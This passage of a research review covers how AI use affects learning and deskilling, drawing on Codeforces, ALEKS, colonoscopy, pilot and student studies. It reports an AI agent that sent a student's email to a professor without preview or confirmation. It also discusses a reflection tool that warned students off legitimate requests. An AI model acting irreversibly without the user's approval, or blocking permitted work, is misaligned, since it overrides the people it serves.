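| 2019 to June 2021 | −10.7 | −0.2 |
| June 2021 to 2024 | −23.1 | +13.7 |

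Neither the finalists' figures nor the −3.8 is distinguishable from zero. Across all non-finalists, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a modest 6% of the average gain of 300 points.

The contrast between finalists and other users is fragile. It is barely significant overall (p = 0.048), and it disappears if the score excludes quick resubmissions, although it then becomes stronger in the newest group. A larger share of finalists than of other users was excluded for practising too little after ChatGPT's release (43.3% against 33.5%). When Yao included less active users, AI-style practice was associated with smaller gains among finalists too.

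Contestants cannot use AI during the ICPC finals, so their results show what they can do without it. Among contestants who had started since mid-2021, those whose practice shifted further towards the AI style were on teams that solved more problems. In this group, each additional standard deviation of shift was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved than the same shift in the oldest group, on an average of 4.8. This result rests on only 67 people, each sharing a score with two teammates, and the trend within the newest group alone narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.055). The IOI results point the same way but are too uncertain to add much.

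### How selection can reverse the picture

Selection into the finals could explain why AI-style practice is associated with slower progress on Codeforces but better results at the ICPC. Suppose 100 programmers practise without AI and each gain 300 rating points. Another 100 practise with AI. Half of them study its explanations and gain 350, while the other half have it solve the problems and gain 200. The AI users average 275, so AI seems to reduce the gain by 25 points. If the qualifying rounds then exclude everyone who gained less than 250, the remaining AI users average 350 and AI seems to increase the gain by 50 points, even though nobody's practice has changed.

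For the same reason, the ICPC result cannot show that AI-style practice would help an ordinary programmer. Someone who relied heavily on AI and still qualified may have had unusual talent or a very good coach. Yao also cannot tell whether contests without AI encourage people to practise properly or only identify those who already do.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that one tool can produce both kinds of learner. Yao cites a three-month experiment in which Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant. When junior lawyers later did a task without it, those who had used the assistant scored no higher on average than those who had not, but more of their scores were either poor or good.

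In a much older case, Gaessler and Piezunka found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Because a chess computer replaces the opponent, the player still has to choose every move, whereas a coding assistant can do the work the learner needs to practise.

### Word problems, graph problems and supervised tests

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) also lacked direct observations of AI use, but it had a better comparison. It used records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. Some ALEKS exercises are word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds. Others ask students to read a graph and move parts of it on the screen, which is much harder to hand over to a chatbot. A new curriculum or a faster website should affect the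 time spent on both kinds, whereas students copying answers from a chatbot should mainly speed up on word problems.

The analysis covers 3.2 million attempts at exercises made between 2015 and 2025. The table shows how much the time spent on word problems had changed, relative to graph problems, eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release.

| Students | Change in time on word problems |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% (not distinguishable from zero) |
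| Middle school | −9.0% |
| High school | −31.3% |
| College | −26.9% |

Time spent on graph problems stayed about the same. High school and college students had been taking slightly longer on word problems before ChatGPT's release, so the drop afterward reversed an existing trend. The effect was largest among students old enough to work unsupervised with their own devices.

The averages do not show how many students changed their habits. If copying an answer cuts the time on a problem from ten minutes to two, copying on about 19% of attempts would produce the whole fall among college students. The study averages the logarithms of times, so the change is 0.19 × ln(0.2) ≈ −0.31, or a fall of about 27%. That 19% could come from every student copying occasionally or from about a fifth of students copying every answer.

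The strongest evidence that AI is responsible comes from comparing supervised and unsupervised students. More than 400 US colleges use a version of ALEKS to place new students in mathematics courses, and students take the test either at home or under supervision. Across 12.2 million response times, unsupervised students became 11.6% faster on word problems relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release, while supervised students showed no such change. If students had become quicker at word problems themselves, the supervised students should have sped up too.

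To see whether knowledge had changed, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at test questions that ALEKS adds at random, regardless of how well a student is doing. They focused on the second test, which students take after a chance to practise. In 6,698 supervised answers, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% confidence interval 2% to 44%). Odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so a 25% fall would take students who used to get 70% right down to about 64%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which would take the same students from 70% to 81%.

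Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI is the only explanation they can find for results rising on unsupervised tests and falling on supervised ones. AI very likely explains the rise, because students can use it during an unsupervised test. The fall could have a separate cause. For example, the pandemic may have disrupted some students' schooling and left them weaker readers, which would hurt them more on word problems than on graphs. The test records begin only in mid-2020, so there are no pre-pandemic results for comparison.

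The fall in study time makes AI a more convincing explanation for the lost knowledge, but the practice records and the test records come from different groups of students. Nobody has tracked individual students to see whether those who copy homework later fail supervised questions. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there, so it would be valuable to repeat the study on another company's platform.

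A repeat of the study would soon need a new comparison, because an agent that can operate a web browser could also read a graph and move its parts. Rismanchian and colleagues expect the boundary between the two kinds of problem to keep shifting.

### Skill in use and skill being formed

These records leave complementary gaps.

| Records | How people used AI | What they could do without it | Same people followed over time |
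|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | Recorded | Not measured | No |
| Anthropic's survey, linked to usage | Recorded | Only what people say about it | No |
| Codeforces | Inferred from practice habits | Measured at the ICPC and IOI | Yes |
| ALEKS | Inferred from the type of problem | Measured in supervised tests | No |

Fan calls the problem with chatbot records the "stock–formation gap". Stock is the skill people already have, and formation is the building of new skill. When someone asks a chatbot for a function that sorts customer records, the request might come from an engineer who has written hundreds of them or a student who has never written one. The conversation can be identical and the code equally good. The engineer is using existing skill, but the student may have missed a chance to learn.

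Chatbot records probably also contain more of the engineers. Fan used Anthropic's data to compare AI use across 670 US occupations. In occupations that usually require at least a bachelor's degree, an average of 12–13% of the work appeared in AI use, compared with less than 1% in occupations that require little preparation. These data don't show whether a particular user was an expert, since trainee and senior accountants belong to the same occupation. But a company that judged AI by such records would mostly learn how well it serves people who are already trained.

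To close the gap, Fan proposes linking students' conversations, with their consent, to tests they take without AI. Students would take these tests before the course, straight after the work and again after a delay, with some unfamiliar problems included. Researchers would label each message by topic and by who did the planning, writing, checking and correcting. They could then calculate each student's change in unassisted skill, ΔK, and compare it with how that student had divided the work with the AI.

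Such a study would have to be large. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. A difference of 0.4 requires 100 people per group, 0.2 requires 400, and 0.1 requires 1,600. Fan recommends planning for differences of 0.1 to 0.2, because ordinary use is more varied than use in an experiment and labelling errors add noise to the results. Students in the same class also resemble one another, which raises the required group sizes further.

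Existing data cannot easily replace such a study. Fan tried an existing set of conversations and grades from 181 university students, who scored much higher on assignments with AI than on supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and how much they counted, so the gap could not be attributed to AI. The sample was also too small to compare different ways of using AI.

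Even thousands of linked records would not remove self-selection, so Fan suggests randomising the chatbot's default settings where possible. Fan would also let students refuse to take part without academic penalty, and keep the records away from anyone who grades or disciplines students. Students who feared that these people could see their records would probably take their most revealing questions to another chatbot.

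## Over-reliance and the loss of skills people already had

AI can also harm people who already know how to do a task. They may accept wrong answers they could have caught (over-reliance) or lose skills they stop practising (deskilling). Researchers can detect over-reliance in a single session, but to detect deskilling they need an earlier measure of the person's skill for comparison.

### Choosing what to hand over

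To delegate well, people need to know which tasks they would get wrong. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, tested this in two main experiments with 902 participants. Participants labeled photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing each label from a list of ten. Some could instead pass a photograph to an image-recognition network, without first seeing its answer. In another condition, the network went first and passed some photographs to the person.

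People paired with the network labeled photographs better than the network alone only when the network chose which photographs to delegate. The network gives each answer a score that estimates how likely it is to be right, and a low score marks a photograph worth passing to the person. People were willing to use the network, but they misjudged which photographs they could label themselves. Fügener and colleagues then taught participants to answer when certain and delegate when uncertain. Participants followed this rule carefully, but their results improved only slightly.

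Suppose a person would label 70 of 100 photographs correctly and the network 75, including 15 of the 30 that the person would get wrong. If the person gave the network exactly those 30, together they would label 85 correctly. If the person gave it 30 at random, they would average 71.5, which is worse than leaving all 100 to the network.

These delegation experiments test the decision to hand over a task, not the review of the result. Fügener and colleagues cite research that found training barely improves people's judgement of what they know, so students may be no worse than professionals at that decision. But the rule taught in the experiments would suit students badly, because a student who delegated every problem they were unsure about would get good marks and practise only what they could already do.

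Yao summarises a later experiment by the same researchers that is closer to augmentation, because people received advice from an AI. The advice made each person more accurate but made their answers more alike, and groups with AI did far worse than groups without it. Suppose five people each answer 70% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote would be right about 84% of the time. If advice raises each person to 75% but leads all five to the same answers, the vote is right only 75% of the time.

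The participants had stopped using knowledge that the AI lacked, though they had probably not forgotten any of it. The same could happen in a seminar where everyone has asked the same chatbot, even if each student arrives better prepared.

### Accepting answers with little scrutiny

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what people do with an answer once they have it. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, which is known for questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

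Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o according to The Algorithmic Bridge, and then give any answer they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly, at random.

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. Compared with people working alone, participants in the first experiment were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. The pattern persisted under time pressure. Paying people for each correct answer and telling them after each question whether they had been right may have weakened the pattern but did not eliminate it.

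Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the AI's judgement as their own. They contrast it with deliberately offloading a limited job to a tool such as a calculator. In this report's terms, cognitive surrender is delegation with little review. We cannot tell from the scores alone how little people reviewed, because someone who read a wrong explanation carefully and found it convincing would lose the same marks as someone who barely read it.

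Relying on the chatbot could also be reasonable, because with these averages, access to it raises the total score as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time (0.375 × 25 = 0.625 × 15). This chatbot made mistakes because it was told to, and a late-2026 model would seldom fail a puzzle of this kind. Most people, including students, would therefore score higher by surrendering, but the students would get no practice at resisting the tempting answer. The gains and losses are all in assisted performance, so they don't show whether anyone's own reasoning got worse.

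Skill at a task does not reliably protect people from this error. Yao cites a study by Jussupow and colleagues in which both experienced radiologists and novice physicians made more wrong diagnoses when AI gave them wrong advice than when they had no advice. The problem also predates chatbots. Qadir and Mumtaz report that in research by Skitka and colleagues, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid missed 55% of the events it failed to flag and almost always followed its wrong instructions.

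Abdel-Karim and colleagues, whom Yao also cites, found that physicians reflected more critically when an AI's output conflicted with their own assessment, and more shallowly when the two agreed. A beginner who asks the AI before forming a view has no assessment of their own for its output to conflict with.

### The colonoscopy study

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. But the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

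In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. This is augmentation because the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove. For a separate trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

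Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the roughly three months before the centres installed the system and the roughly three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the installation and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, about 39 of the later patients had adenomas that the endoscopists missed but would have found a few months earlier.

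But the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never got AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload, rather than the AI, might be responsible. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

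The mix of patients also changed. The later group was slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and included more men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the later group. They could not adjust fully for why patients had a colonoscopy, because the reason was not recorded for 37% of them.

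The examinations with AI make the result harder to interpret. Their detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% that the same doctors had achieved without AI a few months before. The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, with the AI making up part of the loss. But both later rates could also be lower because the new patients had fewer adenomas.

The fall also varied greatly between centres.

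| Centre | Detection rate without AI, before | Detection rate without AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it would explain the overall fall only if the four centres' combined rate had been unusually high in the first three months.

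Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still did 47% of their examinations without AI, and three months is a short time to lose a skill they had practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while an AI was looking for polyps. If the cause is reduced attention, the doctors' performance might recover soon after they stop using AI.

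### Later colonoscopy studies

To test the effect of removing AI, a Norwegian trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. A study in Kraków compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, over the first 1,000 examinations that each then did without AI (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). The table shows detection rates in examinations without AI.

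| Study | Endoscopists | No earlier use of AI | After using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6 newly trained, in two groups | 30.3% | 35.5% |

For the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the AI was removed, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This is consistent with a modest loss, but not one as large as the 31% estimated in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect may be temporary.

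The difference may have other causes. The experienced Norwegians did not find more polyps while they had AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The 5 mm threshold would also hide a loss confined to very small growths. This matters because the number of advanced adenomas found per examination in Poland hardly changed.

The inexperienced Norwegians are closer to students, although each had already done at least 100 colonoscopies. With AI, they found polyps in 39.5% of examinations. Their rate of 36.3% in the last phase mostly reflects which doctors did the examinations, since three of the seven did 25 or fewer, so it doesn't show a lasting gain. After allowing for differences between the doctors, their odds of finding a polyp were about the same as at the start. They performed better with AI, but the trial found no clear evidence that they gained or lost skill from using it.

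Orzeszko and colleagues report a gain among beginners. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer inspecting each bowel, perhaps because constant alerts during training had taught them to look more carefully. But each group had only three doctors, so one unusually thorough person could produce much of the gain, no matter how many patients they examined.

In Japan, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) installed AI in half of one centre's examination rooms and followed its endoscopists for three years (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, while the others' performance did not change. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, and the study had no group that worked entirely without AI for comparison. In a *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura writes that the studies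 of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to support firm conclusions. None of the four studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI.

### Pilots and the ironies of automation

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. An autopilot follows a course the pilot has set, so the pilot mostly supervises. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised.

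The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks, though this is only a correlation. The simulator sessions show which skills were weak, but not how far each had declined. Airline pilots must have been able to do all of this once, so some loss is likely.

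The distinction between manual and mental skills matters for students because a chatbot takes over mental work. The skills pilots retained were ones they had practised until they were almost automatic, and few students have practised regression or essay writing that much.

Bainbridge explained in 1983 why such losses are dangerous. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person mostly watches, but has to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest. Suppose an operator used to make 1,000 adjustments a year, ten of them in emergencies. If a machine makes the 990 routine ones, the operator faces the same ten emergencies with 99% less practice. Qadir and Mumtaz likewise argue that the need for skilled human judgement grows as systems become more automated.

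How much goes wrong may depend on what the machine does. Onnasch and colleagues' analysis of many automation studies, cited by Følstad and colleagues, found that aids which only gather or analyse information usually improve routine work without making people worse at handling failures. A polyp detector is such an aid, which is another reason to be cautious about the Polish result. An agent that also decides and acts is closer to the systems that worried Bainbridge.

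Some skills may not be worth keeping. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), once worried that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. This is a fair reply to Bainbridge where failures can be handled with the newer technology itself. It is less reassuring when a person still has to notice the failure, as someone reviewing an agent's report does.

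Bainbridge also saw that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience. Students who start with AI are like those successors. They have no earlier skill to fall back on when the AI fails, so the argument applies more strongly to them than to the pilots.

### General-purpose AI

Polyp detectors and autopilots are poor models of a chatbot in some ways. A detector does one narrow job, and the doctor still performs the examination when it is on. A chatbot or agent can take over the planning, the writing and much of the judging in almost any subject, so its users could stop practising far more skills. They can also learn from it by asking why an answer is right, whereas a detector draws a box around a polyp without explaining why.

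The little evidence on experienced workers with this kind of AI is mixed. Yao cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of call-centre staff who had a generative AI assistant. During outages, they still handled chats faster than before they had the assistant. They had also gained experience in the meantime, and speed does not measure quality, but the result shows no sign of deskilling. In the experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues, senior lawyers who had used an AI assistant for three months did better than the control group on a later task without it.

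Recruiters given a high-quality AI tool in a study by Dell'Acqua disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. The call-centre staff and the lawyers kept working on the task alongside the AI, while the recruiters let it decide. This difference fits the idea that augmentation preserves skill better than delegation, but the three studies differ in too many other ways to establish that.

Deskilling can also affect students who have already learned a skill. A student who learned to run a regression by hand in the first year and then delegated every analysis to AI for two years might no longer be able to run one by hand.

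An expert's use of a tool can also leave beginners with less practice. Yao describes Beane's research on robotic surgery, where the expert at the console controlled the whole operation. Surgeons no longer needed much help from trainees, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, though some trainees found other ways to learn.

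## What learners and junior workers say they hand over

Surveys and interviews can show why people gave work to an AI and how they felt about it afterwards, which usage records and test scores rarely do. They also cover work people do outside the chat window. They are weaker evidence of what people did, because people forget, guess, or give the answer they think a teacher wants to hear. They also cannot establish what people learned, because people often misjudge their own learning.

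Some researchers have tried to get closer to actual behaviour. *Characterizing Students’ LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* uses reports that students handed in with their weekly assignments, so they had less time to forget. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) records whether users carry out each operation themselves or pass it to an agent. Amoozadeh and Nam (2024), in *Student-AI Interaction*, watched 15 beginners work on Python tasks with ChatGPT. In about a third of cases, the student pasted in the whole task without trying anything first, and few students checked the answers. A survey might not have revealed this, because the students might have said only that they used ChatGPT "for help".

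### Twelve academic tasks

In *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration*, Dan (2026) surveyed students on an online master's programme in computer science at the Georgia Institute of Technology. For each of twelve academic tasks, the students used five-point scales to rate how much AI should ideally do to support learning and how much they used it. Dan analysed responses from 44 of the 57 students who completed the survey, those who used AI at least occasionally for coursework.

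The survey's "red light" zone was for tasks on which students use AI more than they want to, but Dan names no task in it. On most of the twelve tasks, students wanted more automation than they used. The table covers ten of them.

| Task | Actual use, compared with what students wanted |
|---|---|
| Debugging code | About the same |
| Summarising articles, summarising class notes | Slightly lower |
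| Correcting grammar, formatting citations, getting feedback on drafts | Lower |
| Writing emails to staff | Lower |
| Planning study, making flashcards, finding resources | Much lower |

Dan suggests that students trust AI with debugging because they can test the result by running the program. But being able to test the result may be a poor guide to what they should hand over. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers with AI fell furthest behind those without it on questions about debugging. By contrast, students' concerns about brainstorming with AI suggested that they saw coming up with ideas as central to owning their work and learning from it.

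The absence of "red light" tasks is only weak evidence that students don't overuse AI, because averages can hide heavy users. If ten students all want a level of 3, and eight use AI at level 2 while two use it at level 5, average use is 2.6, which is below 3 even though two students exceed it. A 3 also means shared responsibility on the scale for desired use but "moderate" use on the scale for actual use, so part of the gap may come from the wording.

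### An email that went out too soon

*Assistant or Actor?* studied 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech, most of whom had little experience with agents. The researchers chose the five jobs that students delegated, so the results show how students felt about handing over each job, but not which jobs they would have picked. Students gave ratings from 1 to 5 after each job.

| Job | Success | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask before acting |
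|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent sent the email without showing a preview or asking for confirmation. Most thought the email was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send it but still expected to review it first. The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning that a user regrets an action they would not have authorised, even if the agent did it well. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file, though the schedule was useful.

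The researchers think students objected because an email reaches another person and cannot be recalled. They argue that high stakes alone do not explain the reaction, since choosing the wrong file for an assignment could be worse but caused much less concern. However, the agent only identified the file, and the students would still have decided whether to submit it. The email also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the discomfort may have been about its quality. The researchers accept that the jobs differed in too many ways to isolate one cause.

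None of the students said they regretted losing practice, but the survey asked what was confusing, risky, useful or frustrating, so they had little reason to mention learning. A preview would probably have satisfied most of them. It would also have let them practice checking an email to a professor, but not writing one.

### Junior engineers in unfamiliar code

People at work may feel the loss of practice more directly, because they have to maintain what they hand over. In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied 20 professional software engineers in summer 2025. They began by asking five senior engineers to describe tasks that call for judgement built up over years, then to rate one another's examples. This was an adaptation of the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymous proposals until they agree. The researchers turned the winning example into a web application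 that froze without showing an error message.

Ten juniors, each with at most a year of full-time experience, had 30 minutes to fix the application's three bugs. They used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and could let the agent change the code or only ask it questions. Five fixed all three bugs, three fixed two bugs, one fixed a single bug and one fixed none.

The seniors said they delegate carefully in their own work. They start with a plan, explain the change to the AI in detail, hand over small pieces and insist on edits short enough to review. In unfamiliar code, they might ask for a diagram or the pros and cons of a design, but they make the design decisions themselves. The juniors said they work in much the same way on code they know well.

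Juniors working in unfamiliar code tended either to rely on the agent too much or to avoid it. J10 knew little about React, the toolkit behind the application, and relied heavily on the agent. They fixed one bug and compared the experience to "free-falling". J7 had a similar gap in knowledge but mostly asked about concepts, fixed no bugs, and later wished they had used the agent more. J5 let the agent fix all three bugs, then asked how the fixes worked and took notes. Yan and Gašević expect this kind of delegation followed by study to preserve learning, but nobody tested what J5 remembered.

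The juniors were under pressure to use AI. Several said they would have used less of it with more time, and 16 of the 20 engineers said their employers actively encouraged its use. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026) found similar pressure among people fixing database queries. Some treated the AI as a teaching assistant and limited its role to help themselves learn. Others used it like a calculator, and one said they would probably just paste in the query "because I'm busy". People can choose the faster way to use AI even when they know another would teach them more.

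Some juniors disliked the result. J8 was uneasy about putting their name to AI-written code, saying, "I have no idea why it works." After the debugging task, the juniors' average confidence that they could code without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5. The study had no comparison group, so a hard task might have lowered their confidence even without AI. The three who had started at 5 all lowered their rating, but they had no room to raise it.

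Five other seniors then reviewed the juniors' work without knowing whose it was. Each reviewed two juniors, spending about 12 minutes per junior reading their code, explanation of the bugs and prompts. The seniors liked it when juniors made small requests and asked how the code worked before asking the agent to change it. One saw a "prompting spiral" in J10's record, where the junior kept making requests without reading the replies. Another pointed out that reviewers could not tell from the record whether juniors had read the agent's output or just kept clicking "accept".

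Feng and colleagues suggest that juniors submit their code with two or three important prompts and a short explanation of their approach that they write themselves. The explanation seems more useful than the prompts, because juniors would have to produce the reasoning. The proposal is untested, and reviewers are already short of time.

The contrast between seniors and juniors is less certain than it looks. The seniors described their habits mostly from memory, while the juniors worked under a time limit in a program they had never seen. Feng and colleagues warn against comparing the groups directly. Some seniors might also have let the agent take over if they had faced the same frozen application.

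### When developers had to explain their own code

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) compared developers' accounts with their behaviour. They surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers but including 13 students. They also watched 14 developers, five of them juniors, build a small application with their own AI tools.

In the survey, 93.1% agreed that AI had at some point solved a problem for them that they could not explain afterwards. A quarter said they read every line of AI-generated code before running it. That share was roughly one in ten among people with up to seven years of programming experience, and about half among those with eight or more. People who read more carefully also reported fewer hidden bugs in code they had accepted. Both answers are self-reported, so the link might partly reflect how conscientious people are, or think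 they are.

In each observed session, the researchers asked the developer to explain, fix or change part of the application. Three people who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, and three others could not find it. Two more had typed almost none of their code but found the right file just as quickly. Their teams' standing instructions had made the AI organise the program in a way they already knew.

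Latif and colleagues conclude that understanding depended on whether people had written the code, had read it deliberately or knew its conventions, rather than on seniority. The sessions fit that conclusion but cannot rule out an effect of experience. All three people who could not find the code were juniors, although one junior who had written the critical parts was among the fastest. Conventions also give beginners little help, because they have not learned any yet.

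The "competence paradox" in the paper's title is that people need a second kind of expertise to use tools sold as a substitute for expertise. They have to plan the work, write instructions and decide what to check. Even experienced developers can lack this skill, as one with 14 years in the job said he did. A student learning to program with an agent therefore has to learn both programming and how to direct the agent, and can visibly improve at directing it while neglecting programming.

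The survey asked which tasks developers delegate most, but not which they refuse to delegate. In the observed sessions, many kept project setup, login systems or database design for themselves, mainly because mistakes there have serious consequences. A learner who did the same would keep the riskiest parts of a project, which may not be the parts they most need to practise. One developer in the sessions said AI was best suited to setting up a project's folders, but then spent longer rearranging the AI's folders than others had spent creating theirs by hand.

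### An AI that asks learners to think

A second AI could monitor whether learners hand over too much. In *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied ChatWise, a browser extension of this kind that some of them had helped develop. It reads a student's messages to ChatGPT and gives feedback, such as a question about what the student has already considered. It does not change ChatGPT's answers.

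In a workshop, 18 graduate students at a European technical university either reviewed a research paper or solved two easy programming problems, first with ChatGPT alone and then with ChatWise added. They then discussed the experience and redesigned the tool. Fan and colleagues used the students' messages, comments and sketches to distinguish three kinds of authority, which they call task, cognitive and interaction agency.

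| Authority over | What the learner decides | How a tool that prompts reflection can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The task | What to do next and when to move on | A pause for reflection delays the next step |
| The thinking | Which reasoning to do alone and which to delegate | The tool may treat sensible delegation as a mistake |
| The interaction | When and how the AI takes part | The tool may interrupt, or decide what help suits the learner |

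Supporting one kind of authority can weaken another. One writing student said ChatWise helped them "snap out of autopilot mode", as its designers intended. But a programming student who had finished a solution and only wanted ChatGPT to fix a small formatting error got a red warning about asking for direct help. Another followed ChatWise's advice to break a problem into smaller steps, then got critical messages about the smaller requests too. The messages also covered what one student was typing, and disappeared before another had time to use them.

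In the chat records, students tended to follow the advice when they were clarifying a task or outlining an approach, and to ignore it when they wanted complete code, a full draft, or a change to wording or format. Skipping reflection probably does little harm when the request is about format, but a student who asks for complete code may be handing over the whole exercise. To tell the two apart, a tool needs information about what the student has already done.

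### Should learners be free to refuse?

The argument for compulsory friction is that learners often choose what is easy now over what helps them later. Even students in the chatbot group of *(Im)Paired Programming* wanted an agent for new tasks, though agent users understood their code less well. Klein and colleagues, whom Fan and colleagues cite, argue that effortless help undermines sustained thinking and want firmer structures to protect that thinking. Timing strengthens their case, since three ChatWise users said they lost interest in reflecting once ChatGPT had produced an answer, and 10 of the 17 individual redesigns put the feedback before the student sends the message. And teachers already limit students' choices, for instance by banning notes in exams.

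However, an AI that decides when a student must reflect can be wrong, as it was about the formatting error. A student who cannot dismiss it then loses time and may lose patience. Deciding when to seek help is also a skill, and students practise it less if software always decides for them. Fan and colleagues want learners to be able to reject, postpone or challenge the tool's advice. They do not think every extra control helps, and they present their designs as proposals that still need testing.

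Denny (2025) warns that strict tools may also drive students to ordinary chatbots, where teachers cannot see what they ask. To study how students seek help, Denny and colleagues gave students in an introductory programming class an assistant with guardrails they could choose to use.

Suppose a reflection prompt adds 4 points to a later unassisted test for each student who uses it, and nothing for those who don't. In a class of 100, the average gain is 2.4 points if the prompt is compulsory and 40 students leave for another chatbot, and 2.8 points if it is optional and 70 students keep it on. If gains varied between students, the optional version could still do worse, because the 30 who switch it off might be the ones who would have gained most. Students who like to avoid effort are probably overrepresented among those 30.

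Requiring an attempt before the AI tool helps seems most justified when a teacher has set an exercise to build a particular skill. The tool could let students who have already made an attempt say so. The requirement is much harder to justify for a working adult, or for a student who wants a citation formatted, because there is no good reason to override their judgement of what is worth learning.

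The ChatWise workshop cannot settle the dispute, because it did not measure learning and its participants already knew about AI and the design of learning tools. A direct test would randomly assign students to get prompts they can dismiss, prompts they cannot dismiss, or no prompts, and then test everyone without AI. It would have to include the scores of students who left for another chatbot, since leaving is one of the effects of making prompts compulsory.
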